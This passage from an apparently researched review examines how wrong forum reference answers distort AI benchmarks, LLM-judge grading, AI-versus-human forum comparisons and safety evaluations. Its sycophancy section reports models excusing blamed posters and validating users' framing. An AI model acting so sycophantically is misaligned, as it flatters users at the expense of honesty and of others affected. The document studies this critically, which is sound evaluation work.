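The table gives each judge's average error compared with human markers, as a share of the available marks. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows what share of the solutions would have to be false before the judge did better without any solutions.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution | Break-even share of false solutions |
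|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |

All five judges did worse with a false solution than with none. In many of the largest errors, a judge gave a correct answer almost no marks because it differed from the false solution. The break-even shares are only rough guides for forum data, where mistakes are less mechanical and not all questions are about physics. But if a fifth of a forum's answers are wrong, some judges may grade better without using the forum's answers as references.

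The false solutions distorted the order of the answers much less. The correlation between the human marks and the five judges' average mark was 0.885 with correct solutions and 0.772 with false ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment ranked individual answers, not models. It also provides little evidence about shared errors, because GPT-3.5's answers would rarely have contained the same mistake as a randomly altered solution.

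Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested answers that matched a wrong reference. In one question about goalkeepers, they replaced the reference "Gianluigi Buffon" with either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or someone who was not a footballer. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so an answer naming Lehmann should pass if the reference also named him.

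Many judges ignored the replacement reference and relied on what they had learned in training. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements. With plausible replacements, it fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges did worst when the answer matched the replacement reference, because they often rejected it.

Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, but it would help an evaluator whose references are wrong. A judge that rejects a false answer despite a matching reference removes model B's unfair advantage. But an evaluator can't rely on this. GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, nearly always followed the reference, with 95.3% accuracy even after random replacements. Judges were also more willing to accept plausible mistakes, and forum mistakes are usually plausible. When the replacement matched a judge's own answer,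 the judge almost always followed it. A judge that has learned a forum's myth would therefore probably pass any answer that repeats it.

### Correct answers that don't match the reference

Even when a reference is true, it may leave out other correct answers. Feng and colleagues found that an LLM judge given only a question's list of reference answers was too strict on 66 of 624 trivia answers and too lenient on 5, mostly because the lists were incomplete. On 26 answers wrongly marked incorrect based on the references, such judges averaged about 0.3 out of 1, while judges also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

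Errors that all go in one direction can still change which option looks best. Feng and colleagues compared ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers, using 141 answers that people had also graded. A program that required an exact match with the references rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. This made the model look overconfident, so adjustments that lowered its confidence appeared to help. They reduced the average squared gap between confidence and correctness by 0.239 when the program graded the answers, but increased it by 0.103 when people did.

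If a system only showed answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, wrongly choosing the adjustments would have hidden 57 more correct answers per 100 answers, but only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the adjustments were only 0.017 worse than the original confidence by human grades, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forum questions often have many more good answers than trivia questions. The ELI5 question "What causes traffic?" could have dozens. Krishna and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, works on such questions, using about 12 Reddit replies per question as references. They also scored two kinds of fake answers that a useful measure should score lowest.

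| Answer scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an AI system from 2020 | 16.1 |
| A random Reddit reply to a different question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another AI system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest Reddit reply to the question | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

On ROUGE-L, repeating the question scored higher than two real systems, and Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher than the human reply. Yet when volunteers compared that system's answers with the human replies, they preferred the human reply 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time. The volunteers were mostly computer science students who often didn't know the subject, so their preferences don't measure accuracy. Still, they noticed that the system's answers often wandered off topic, which the ROUGE-L scores did not reflect.

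These systems are obsolete, but the problem also affects newer ones. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small open models answer questions posted on r/AskReddit in September 2025, after the models' training data ended. They compared each answer with all the direct replies to the question, typically 14. As a baseline, they also compared the replies with the model's answer to a different question.

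Cosine similarity, which compares texts by their overall meaning, gave very different scores to real and mismatched answers (Cohen's d of about 2), but its scores barely differed among the five models (d below 0.1). Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

Another measure, BERTScore precision, did seem to separate the models, with d as high as 0.63, but this fell to 0.09 once Krishnappa and colleagues allowed for answer length. Similarly, on ROUGE-L, the two models with the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words, scored 21 to 22, while the two with the longest, at about 32 words, scored around 17. The Reddit replies averaged 19 words, and ROUGE-L penalises words that don't appear in the reply. An evaluator might easily conclude that the terser models agreed more with Reddit.

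The five models may really have been about equally good. They were similar in size, and three LLM judges also found little difference between them. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ranking to compare with, so we can't tell whether cosine similarity missed a real difference. But the study does show that a measure can pass an obvious sanity check and still not help anyone choose a model.

### When rankings survive

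Krishna's and Krishnappa's studies used Reddit data, but they tested ways of comparing answers, not the effect of correcting false references. The best evidence on corrections comes from studies of photographs and database queries, and the results differ sharply.

Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a test of 10,980 images, and estimated that between 36% and 44% had a wrong label. The corrected labels came from human relabelling for about half the images and from two AI judges for the rest. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors fell on images flagged as mislabelled. After the corrections, the best model's score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%, but the ranking of 103 models barely changed. About 95% of pairs kept their order, and no model in the top ten moved by more than one place.

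These scores could only go up, because Guo added correct labels without removing the wrong ones. Models that had repeated a wrong label therefore kept their credit. In a stricter check on images that people had relabelled, only the correct labels counted. The best model gained about 9 points from answers wrongly marked incorrect under the old labels but lost about 8 points from answers wrongly marked correct, so its score rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The ranking again changed little, with top-ten models moving by at most two places.

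By contrast, Jin and Zhu's corrections reshuffled the ranking of SQL agents. They took 100 random questions from the BIRD test, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The agent in second place fell to eleventh, and agents moved five places on average. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean no change.

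A small sample doesn't fully explain this, since the agents' ranking on the uncorrected 100 questions was close to their ranking on the full test (a correlation of 0.85). Besides correcting wrong references, Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 unclear questions and corrected the background information for 17, so some agents may have gained from a clearer task rather than from the corrected references.

Both tests had many errors, so the error rate alone can't explain why one ranking held up and the other changed. The mix of models tested probably matters more. Guo's 103 classifiers differed widely in ability, and many had trained on the same ImageNet labels, which may have led them to repeat similar mistakes. The SQL agents used very different methods, and a few points could move an agent several places. Forum-based tests of today's leading models may be more like the SQL test, because those models' scores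 are often close together.

When models are that close, chance alone can change their order. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much rankings would change if a test used a different sample of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems from GitHub, the two models tied for ninth place could plausibly have ranked anywhere from fifth to twenty-first. If correcting the references moves a model by two or three places on such a test, the move alone doesn't show that the new ranking is better.

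A ranking can also be wrong because the references have something in common with one of the systems being ranked. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines a test of how well systems find personal information in text. Two annotators labelled each text separately. When they disagreed and nobody reviewed the case, the test's builders almost always used the first annotator's labels as the reference.

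Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored both annotators' work as if it came from two AI systems. The first annotator led by 91.6 to 88.8 against the original references, but the two were practically tied, at 86.7 and 86.8, against new references from independent experts. In Hindi, the first annotator went from 4 points ahead to 1.3 behind, although the 1.3-point gap could be chance. Because the annotators were human, the size of the effect may not carry over to models. But a model that has trained heavily on a forum could gain a similar advantage when the references come from that forum.

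Finally, when a test becomes too easy, its builders often keep only the questions that current models fail. This can make the problem worse, because many of those questions have wrong references. In Guo's study, 11.1% of all the ImageNet images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. Filtering a Stack Overflow dataset in the same way would probably also raise its share of wrong references, unless the models had learned the site's mistakes.

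## What comparisons of AI and human forum answers show

A test that uses human answers as the reference can't show that AI has surpassed the people who wrote them, because a model can't outscore the reference.

In *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024) put 768 Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and measured each model's "reliability" by how similar its answers were to the accepted ones. They conclude that the models challenge human expertise "yet do not outperform it for some domains". But on cosine similarity, one of their measures, an answer identical to the accepted one gets the maximum score of 1, so a model can't outperform the accepted answer in any domain. The scores can show only that GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the accepted ones than Llama 2's were.

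An evaluator could instead score a second human answer against the same reference, as Krishna and colleagues did with Reddit replies. The human answer can then score lower than the AI answer, but the test still measures how closely each one resembles a single person's answer.

Blind side-by-side rating removes the limit, but the result then depends heavily on whose answers the AI competes with.

### ChatGPT and Reddit's physicians in 2022

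*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) became a model for later medical studies. The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had answered a question on r/AskDocs. They used public questions because US privacy law ruled out using messages from patients in health systems. In December 2022, during ChatGPT's first month, they entered the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session running GPT-3.5.

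Three of five licensed health professionals judged each pair of answers. They saw the answers in random order, with phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. Each evaluator chose the better answer and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
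| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations (95% confidence interval 75.0% to 81.8%). The interval is about as narrow as it would be if all 585 evaluations were independent, but three evaluators judged each pair of answers, and their verdicts are probably correlated. Even if the three had always agreed, the interval would widen only to about 73% to 84%.

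The evaluators' preferences did not always follow their quality ratings. When one person asked about hitting their head on a metal bar while running, the physician listed warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The evaluators rated this answer higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which they had rated much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer, although ChatGPT's had higher ratings for both quality and empathy.

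The study has four main weaknesses, all of which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge to some extent.

- **Length.** Evaluators may have mistaken long answers for empathetic ones. Ayers and colleagues reply that ChatGPT stayed ahead when they looked only at longer physician replies. Its share of preferences fell to 71.4% for replies above the median length and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. But the longest quarter starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so even this check mostly compares short answers with long ones.
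- **Accuracy.** Nobody checked the answers separately for errors or invented facts. The reply is that accuracy formed part of the quality rating. A clinician would probably notice dangerous advice but could easily miss a wrong detail in a 200-word answer.
- **Independence.** The evaluators were also co-authors. They did not know which answer was ChatGPT's, but the style may have given it away, and the study reports no check of this.
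- **The comparator.** The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, without medical records or an existing relationship with the patient. A quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. Ayers and colleagues call the use of forum exchanges their main limitation.

The results support testing whether chatbots could draft replies for clinicians to edit, but they don't show that GPT-3.5 gave better advice than a doctor would give their own patient.

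### Newer models on the same forum

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* again used questions from r/AskDocs, but tested much stronger models. On 3 June 2025, its researchers collected the 50 most recent health questions and the most upvoted physician-tagged reply to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions that August. Four medical practitioners then rated all 150 answers in ten domains, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy.

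More than 90% of Gemini's ratings were positive in nine of the ten domains, and GPT-5 reached that level in seven. At least 45% of the ratings for physician-tagged replies were negative in nine domains. The AI answers did significantly better in every domain except referencing, where the results were similar. These raters judged accuracy separately and still rated the AI answers higher, which partly addresses the concern about accuracy in the 2023 study.

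The ten domains overlap, so the shortfalls in nine of them may not be separate failings. Raters started each domain at the lowest rating, and the final rating reflected the most serious limitation they found. A one-line reply could lose marks for safety, completeness and handling of uncertainty just because it doesn't say what to do if symptoms get worse. The rubric was also designed for AI output. Raters did not know which AI model had written an answer, but the paper does not describe blinding them to whether a person had written it.

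OMNI warns against treating the replies as "benchmarks of physician performance or formal clinical care". The study relied on Reddit's credential checks and did not have the physicians' specialties, so a surgeon could have been answering a question about a rash. The results suggest that GPT-5 would usually give a fuller and more accurate answer than r/AskDocs, but they provide little evidence of how either model compares with a doctor in a clinic.

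### Therapists on CounselChat

The 100 professionals in the CounselBench study rated the top-voted therapist answers lowest overall. The ratings for each dimension show where these answers did worst compared with the others. Scores are out of 5, except for factual consistency, which is out of 4. A lower toxicity score is better.

| | Therapists | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
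| Overall quality | 2.60 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 4.29 |
| Empathy | 2.72 | 2.76 | 3.37 | 4.22 |
| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 4.63 |
| Factual consistency | 2.92 | 3.52 | 3.53 | 3.70 |
| Toxicity | 2.56 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 1.36 |
| Flagged for medical advice | 17% | 8% | 7% | 14% |

The therapists scored about the same as Gemini on empathy but much worse than every model on factual consistency and toxicity. When Li and colleagues analysed the low-rated therapist answers, the most common complaints were that the therapists had generalised or made assumptions without enough context (46.7%) and that their tone was inappropriate, such as being dismissive (36.1%). The figures for medical advice are harder to compare because the therapists, unlike the models, were licensed professionals, although they had never met the people they were advising.

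Li and colleagues also had nine LLMs rate the same answers. Most gave higher scores than the professionals did and often gave the models' answers perfect or near-perfect marks for factual consistency. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity ratings, even where professionals had found harmful language. Most also missed every toxic or incorrect sentence that at least two professionals had marked. A study that replaced its human raters with LLM judges could therefore miss the worst answers from both humans and models.

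Every LLM judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, which Li and colleagues treat as a notable departure from the professionals' view. This apparent disagreement matters less because the professionals' ratings of the two models differed by only 0.02.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* chose therapist answers at random and got a similar result. It paired each of 90 questions with one therapist's answer and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. A group of 150 users and 23 licensed therapists rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Using random answers instead of top-voted ones therefore doesn't seem to change whether AI or therapist answers are rated higher on this site, though it could affect the size of the gap.

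Even so, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist than an LLM if they needed support, so preferring an LLM's answers doesn't always mean preferring it as a therapist.

### When physicians won

Physicians did much better in Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. The study compared GPT-3.5's answers with physicians' replies to 70 consecutive queries from 2023. The physicians worked at a German university hospital's drug information centre, which advises other clinicians about medicines. A team drafts each reply and a senior physician approves it, a process the authors estimate takes 30 to 120 minutes.

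Three physicians, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, rated both sets of replies. They preferred the centre's reply 97% to 100% of the time. Each physician's median quality rating was 5 out of 5 for the centre's replies and 2 for ChatGPT's. They found factual errors in 6% to 17% of the centre's replies and in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's. The centre's most serious errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a bleeding risk. ChatGPT's errors included describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

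Krichevsky and colleagues used the same version of ChatGPT and the same quality scale as Ayers and colleagues, and ChatGPT's answers were again much longer than the physicians'. The physicians' typical rating was about 3 in the earlier study and 5 in this one, while ChatGPT's fell from about 4 to 2. Better answers from the physicians explain their higher rating, but they explain ChatGPT's lower one only if its answers looked worse by comparison. The questions probably affected the ratings too. Nearly all came from physicians and concerned particular patients, and they were in German, while most of GPT-3.5's training data was in English.

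The evaluators were co-authors here as well, and they correctly identified ChatGPT's answers 99% to 100% of the time, so the blinding failed. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a study of a similar service in Denmark where raters judged GPT-4's answers to be at least as good as the physicians' in 48 of 49 cases, although those raters were not blinded. The German study is good evidence that GPT-3.5 couldn't match reviewed answers from specialists, but it doesn't show that specialists would beat a current model.

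The choice of clinician also matters. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026) asked 15 clinicians and seven chatbots from late 2023 the same 40 questions about a common weight-loss operation. Two surgeons scored the answers from −1 (completely wrong or potentially harmful) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive), using an answer sheet based mainly on clinical guidelines. The clinicians being tested had not written the answer sheet, so the study avoids the limit described at the start.

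The chatbots averaged 2.55 and the clinicians 1.92. But nine of the 15 clinicians were surgeons still in specialist training, who averaged 1.75. The four senior surgeons averaged 2.36, higher than Llama's 2.15 and not significantly different from GPT-4's 2.94. With only four senior surgeons, the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and GPT-4.

The scoring also penalised caution by giving "I don't know" −1, the same as a harmful answer. A clinician who answered 36 questions perfectly and admitted not knowing the other four would average 2.6. Guessing on those four and earning 1 point each for partial accuracy would raise the average to 2.8. In a clinic, they could look up the answer or ask a colleague, but in this exam they had to answer aloud. The scorers could also tell the clinicians from the chatbots, because the clinicians answered in Persian and the chatbots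 in English.

Izadi and colleagues show that the chatbots did better than a group made up mostly of surgeons in training, under exam conditions. This is stronger evidence that chatbots are better than clinicians than any of the Reddit comparisons provide, but it does not establish that claim.

### Accepted answers on Stack Overflow

In 2023, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5 and found errors in 52% of its answers (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2024).

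The researchers compared each answer with the accepted one and consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They recorded differences from the accepted answer as inconsistencies, which did not automatically count as errors. They found inconsistencies in 78% of ChatGPT's answers and errors in only 52%, so at least 26% of the answers, more than half of the correct ones, differed from the accepted answer without being wrong. Some of the differences were harmless, such as offering four solutions instead of one, but a strict reference-based grader might have failed many of these answers.

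Kabir and colleagues did not grade the accepted answers, so their 52% error rate for a 2023 model doesn't show whether it was better or worse than Stack Overflow's accepted answers. Their standard was also strict, since they counted an answer as incorrect if it misused a single term. Some accepted answers would probably fail that standard too, because many researchers have found outdated or insecure code on the site.

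A smaller part of the study did compare the two. Twelve programmers rated ChatGPT's and human answers to up to eight of the questions, without knowing which was which. They could run the code and search the web, but not Stack Overflow. They rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and preferred them 65% of the time. These results favour Stack Overflow, but they cover only eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The programmers also failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, so their preferences are only a rough guide to which answers were right.

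Using accepted answers as the comparator also hides the times when the forum didn't help. Da Silva and colleagues counted 674,425 questions posted in the five months before ChatGPT's release. By the release date, 37% had no answer and only 32% had an accepted one. (Some of the later questions may have received answers afterwards.)

Suppose a forum answers 63% of questions and gets 90% of those right, while a model answers everything and gets 70% right. The forum leads by 20 points on the questions it answered, but the model leads by 13 points over all questions, because the forum answered only 57% of them correctly. The r/AskDocs studies have the same problem because they included only questions that a physician had answered.

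The selection of questions can determine the human score in advance. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained insecure code. Users had pointed out the security flaw in half of the questions, and nobody had in the other half. The forum's warning rate is therefore 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, whatever its usual rate. The models warned of between 12.6% and 40% of the flaws, depending on the model and the half, so they would score below the forum on the first half and above it on the second.

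Sajadi and colleagues compare the content of the warnings more fairly. When the models warned about a flaw, their answers generally contained more information than Stack Overflow users gave about its cause, how attackers could exploit it and how to fix it.

### Length, tone and failed blinding

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, including the 2023 comparison on r/AskDocs. In five of six direct comparisons, raters found the AI answers significantly more empathetic than the physicians'. When four studies were pooled, the AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on empathy (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average AI answer would be rated more empathetic than about 85% of physicians' answers.

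The ten pooled studies differed by more than chance would explain, and none was a randomised trial. Pooling also can't remove a weakness the studies share. If the physicians in most of them wrote short replies for free or under time pressure, the pooled average reflects that too.

Raters don't always prefer longer answers. In the studies by Krichevsky and colleagues and by Kabir and colleagues, the AI answers were also longer, but raters preferred the human ones. Raters in both studies had to judge correctness, which may have made them less impressed by fluent writing. This is only a partial explanation, because the questions were also more technical than most on r/AskDocs.

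Whether length is a flaw in the comparison depends on what the researchers want to know. A worried parent may be better off with 200 words that explain which symptoms are serious, so the extra length is part of what makes the answer useful. But if researchers want to know whether a physician or a model gives more accurate medical information, length distorts the comparison. They could ask the model for answers as short as the human ones and have raters check the facts separately from the tone.

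Blinding is easier to check, because researchers can ask raters to guess who wrote each answer. Krichevsky's evaluators were almost always right and Kabir's programmers were right 81% of the time, while the participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* were not particularly good at guessing. A rater who recognises an AI answer may score it higher or lower as a result. Krichevsky and colleagues cite evidence that people are biased against medical advice labelled as AI-generated, which would make the results that favour AI look more convincing.

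### What each comparison supports

| Study | Human answers | Who did better | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | volunteer physicians' first replies on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | better than forum replies, on overall impression |
| OMNI | top-voted physician-tagged replies on Reddit | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | better than forum replies |
| Li and colleagues | top-voted therapist answers on CounselChat | all three models | better than forum replies |
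| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* | random therapist answers on CounselChat | the models | better than forum replies, on clarity and tone |
| Izadi and colleagues | clinicians in an oral exam | the chatbots | better than a mostly trainee group, but not clearly better than senior surgeons |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | specialists' reviewed replies | the specialists | GPT-3.5 was worse than clinicians |
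| Kabir and colleagues, 517 questions | not graded | unknown | neither |
| Kabir and colleagues, 12 programmers | Stack Overflow answers | Stack Overflow | GPT-3.5 was worse than forum answers, on eight questions |
| Da Silva and colleagues | accepted answers used as references | humans, by design | neither |

None of these studies compares a current model with clinicians doing their normal work. The physicians who wrote replies for HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and internet access, and their replies were a stronger comparison than any forum post. An even better test would give clinicians real patients' questions and records, along with the amount of time clinicians usually have. Independent raters would then check the clinicians' and the model's answers for errors without knowing who wrote them.

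### When the labels are uncertain

The labels used for scoring can also make comparisons with clinicians misleading, as two radiology studies from 2026 show. The same could happen when experts supply the reference answers for forum questions.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that ignoring disagreement among experts can make a weak performer look as good as a strong one. Suppose one expert's opinion serves as the label for each X-ray. A strong reader always gives the answer most experts would give, and a weak reader tosses a coin. If experts split 90 to 10 on every X-ray, the strong reader matches the label 90% of the time and the weak one 50%. If they split 60 to 40, the scores are 60% and 50%. The strong reader's lead falls from 40 percentage points to 10, even though the reader is just as skilled.

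The study examines this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labeled them and three others served as the human comparators, so the humans did not automatically get full marks. For forum questions, the problem would be worst on posts like the skin photos from Reddit, where three dermatologists agreed on only about half of the diagnoses. A model that ties with Reddit users on those posts might still be much better than them. Separate results for questions on which experts agree would help show whether it is.

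*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) scored 51 participants' labels for medical images, made with and without AI help, against two sets of reference labels. Without help, participants were right 60.4% of the time according to the dataset's original labels and 78.4% according to an independent radiologist reference. With AI help, they scored 80.8% on the independent reference, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). The study calls this a "materially different inference" from the one the original labels supported.

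Part of the rise in the participants' accuracy from 60.4% to 78.4% does not reflect skill. Under the new labels, one diagnosis was much more common than the other, so always choosing it would have scored 77.8%. Averaging the participants' accuracy on the two diagnoses removes this effect, and that average still rose from 60.4% to 76.4%. The original labels had therefore made the participants look considerably worse than they were. Researchers who compare AI with forum users could do the same check by scoring both against the original references and then against expert-corrected ones.

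## How reference errors affect safety evaluations

People use safety evaluations to find AI answers that could hurt someone. When the reference answers come from a forum, an error in one can cause the evaluation to pass a dangerous answer or flag a safe one.

### False reassurance and false alarms

Suppose someone writes on a forum that the worst headache of their life came on within a minute. The top-voted reply says it sounds like a migraine and recommends painkillers and a dark room. But a headache like this can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, so the person should go to hospital at once.

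If the reference answer recommends painkillers and a dark room to someone who needs an ambulance, a model that gives the same advice will pass. This is false reassurance, because the evaluation counts a dangerous answer as safe. A model that tells the person to call an ambulance fails for contradicting the reference, which is a false alarm.

A reference can cause both errors even when everything in it is true. If it leaves out the warning signs, a model gets full marks for leaving them out too, and gets no credit or even loses marks for including them. Omissions like this were the main weakness of the posts on Hyperreal, the forum for people who use drugs.

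False reassurance can lead a developer to release a harmful model. False alarms mostly waste reviewers' time, unless the developer also uses the grades for training. The model may then learn to stop advising people to go to hospital, because answers that do so score badly.

### Why rare harms are hardest to measure

When most of a model's answers are safe, false alarms can outnumber real harms. Suppose a grader flags 80% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and 5% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers from three models.

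| | 2% harmful | 1% harmful | None harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmful answers missed | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Safe answers flagged | 490 | 495 | 500 |
| Measured harm rate | 6.5% | 5.75% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are false | 75% | 86% | 100% |

For the first model, the measured rate is more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false. Halving the true rate lowers the measured rate by less than one percentage point. An evaluator would need to grade about 16,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect grader.

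The Rogan–Gladen formula can recover the true rate of 2% from the measured 6.5%, but only if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates very precisely. If the evaluator assumes a false-positive rate of 6% when it is really 5%, the corrected estimate is 0.7%.

A small difference in how the grader treats two models can also reverse their ranking. Suppose a developer halves a model's harm rate from 2% to 1%, partly by making it recommend urgent care more often. The forum references rarely mention urgent care, so the grader's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. The measured harm rate then rises from 6.5% to 6.7%, although the new version is safer.

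Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose another model still gives harmful answers 2% of the time, but many of them repeat unsafe advice from the forum, so the grader catches only 40% of the harmful answers. Its measured rate is 5.7%, almost the same as for a model that gives harmful answers half as often.

Experts can remove the false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers, which number 650 for the first model. The 40 missed harms are much harder to find, because reviewers would have to read about 230 unflagged answers for each one. Experts may save time by first checking the references for unsafe advice, then reviewing every model's answer to the questions with bad references.

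### Experts' answers can be harmful too

An AI model's harm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people give harmful answers to the same questions. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*. Doctors who treat cancer with radiation wrote down 133 questions that came up in their daily work. The researchers drew 50 at random and gave them to three specialists with at least ten years' experience and to an open medical model based on Llama 3. The specialists could look things up but could not use generative AI.

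The doctor who had asked each question then rated the four answers without being told who wrote them. These doctors judged that 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) and 19 of the specialists' 150 (13%) could be harmful if used in clinical decisions. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

If the researchers had assumed that the specialists' answers were safe, the model would have looked 16 percentage points more harmful than the specialists instead of about 3. The result also depends on which specialist the model is compared with. The three specialists gave 4, 7 and 8 potentially harmful answers, and the model gave 8.

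This doesn't show that the model was as safe as the specialists. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 8 points in the model's favour to 15 points against it. The harm ratings are also subjective, and the blinding was weak, since the doctors correctly identified 78% of the specialists' answers and 72% of the model's. Dennstädt and colleagues advise against using such models as general assistants in clinics. They expect a well-trained doctor, but not a model, to know when a wrong decision could be serious.

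Forum answers need the same scrutiny, since even licensed therapists' replies on CounselChat drew more flags for medical advice than the models' replies did.

### Measuring sycophancy with Reddit verdicts

Social sycophancy is especially hard to measure because no expert can say who is right in most family quarrels. It is a safety concern because a model that always takes the user's side can encourage them to keep treating other people badly.

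ELEPHANT, a widely used test of social sycophancy, relies on r/AmITheAsshole. For its first version, from May 2025, Cheng and colleagues used the top comment on each post as a proxy for the truth, collecting 2,000 posts where it blamed the poster and 2,000 where it did not. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top comment blamed them because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

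On average, eight models excused 42% of the posters whom the top comment blamed, ranging from 18% to 65%. But they also blamed about a quarter of the posters whom the top comment cleared. When limited to a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused the fewest blamed posters but also blamed 47% of those whom the top comment cleared. A model can therefore score well on the first measure simply by blaming more posters.

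Cheng and colleagues call Reddit an "imperfect proxy". Earlier research found that the subreddit judges a disproportionate share of posters not to be at fault, while other critics think its users are too harsh.

The latest version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), drops the 42% measure and tests 11 models, including GPT-5. It still uses the 2,000 posts with blaming verdicts, but now the top-voted human comments serve as a baseline for three behaviours:

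- validating the poster's feelings or point of view
- giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance
- accepting the poster's framing of the situation.

An LLM judge decides whether each reply shows each behaviour. A model's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it minus the share of human comments that show it. On the posts with blaming verdicts, the models averaged 50 points above the human comments for validation, 57 for indirectness and 34 for framing. Cheng and colleagues report an overall gap of 46 points.

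Researchers still use these posts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 of them to compare a model's replies in its chat interface with those from its API. Wrong verdicts probably matter less in that kind of study because both sets of replies come from the same model and concern the same posts.

### If some of the verdicts are wrong

Suppose a model excuses 42 of 100 posters whom the top comment blamed, but 10 of the 100 had done nothing wrong. If the model excuses all 10, it wrongly excuses 32 of the other 90, or about 36%. If it blames all 10, it wrongly excuses 42 of the other 90, or about 47%. A 10% error rate in the verdicts could therefore change the original 42% by about six points, but could not account for all of it.

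The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Commenters were probably divided on the disputable verdicts, and Russo and colleagues found that models usually call the poster's behaviour acceptable in such cases.

Nobody knows how many of the verdicts are wrong, but *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Its 200 participants read posts where both the top comment and a model had blamed the poster. They blamed the poster 62% of the time, cleared the poster 27% of the time and were otherwise unsure.

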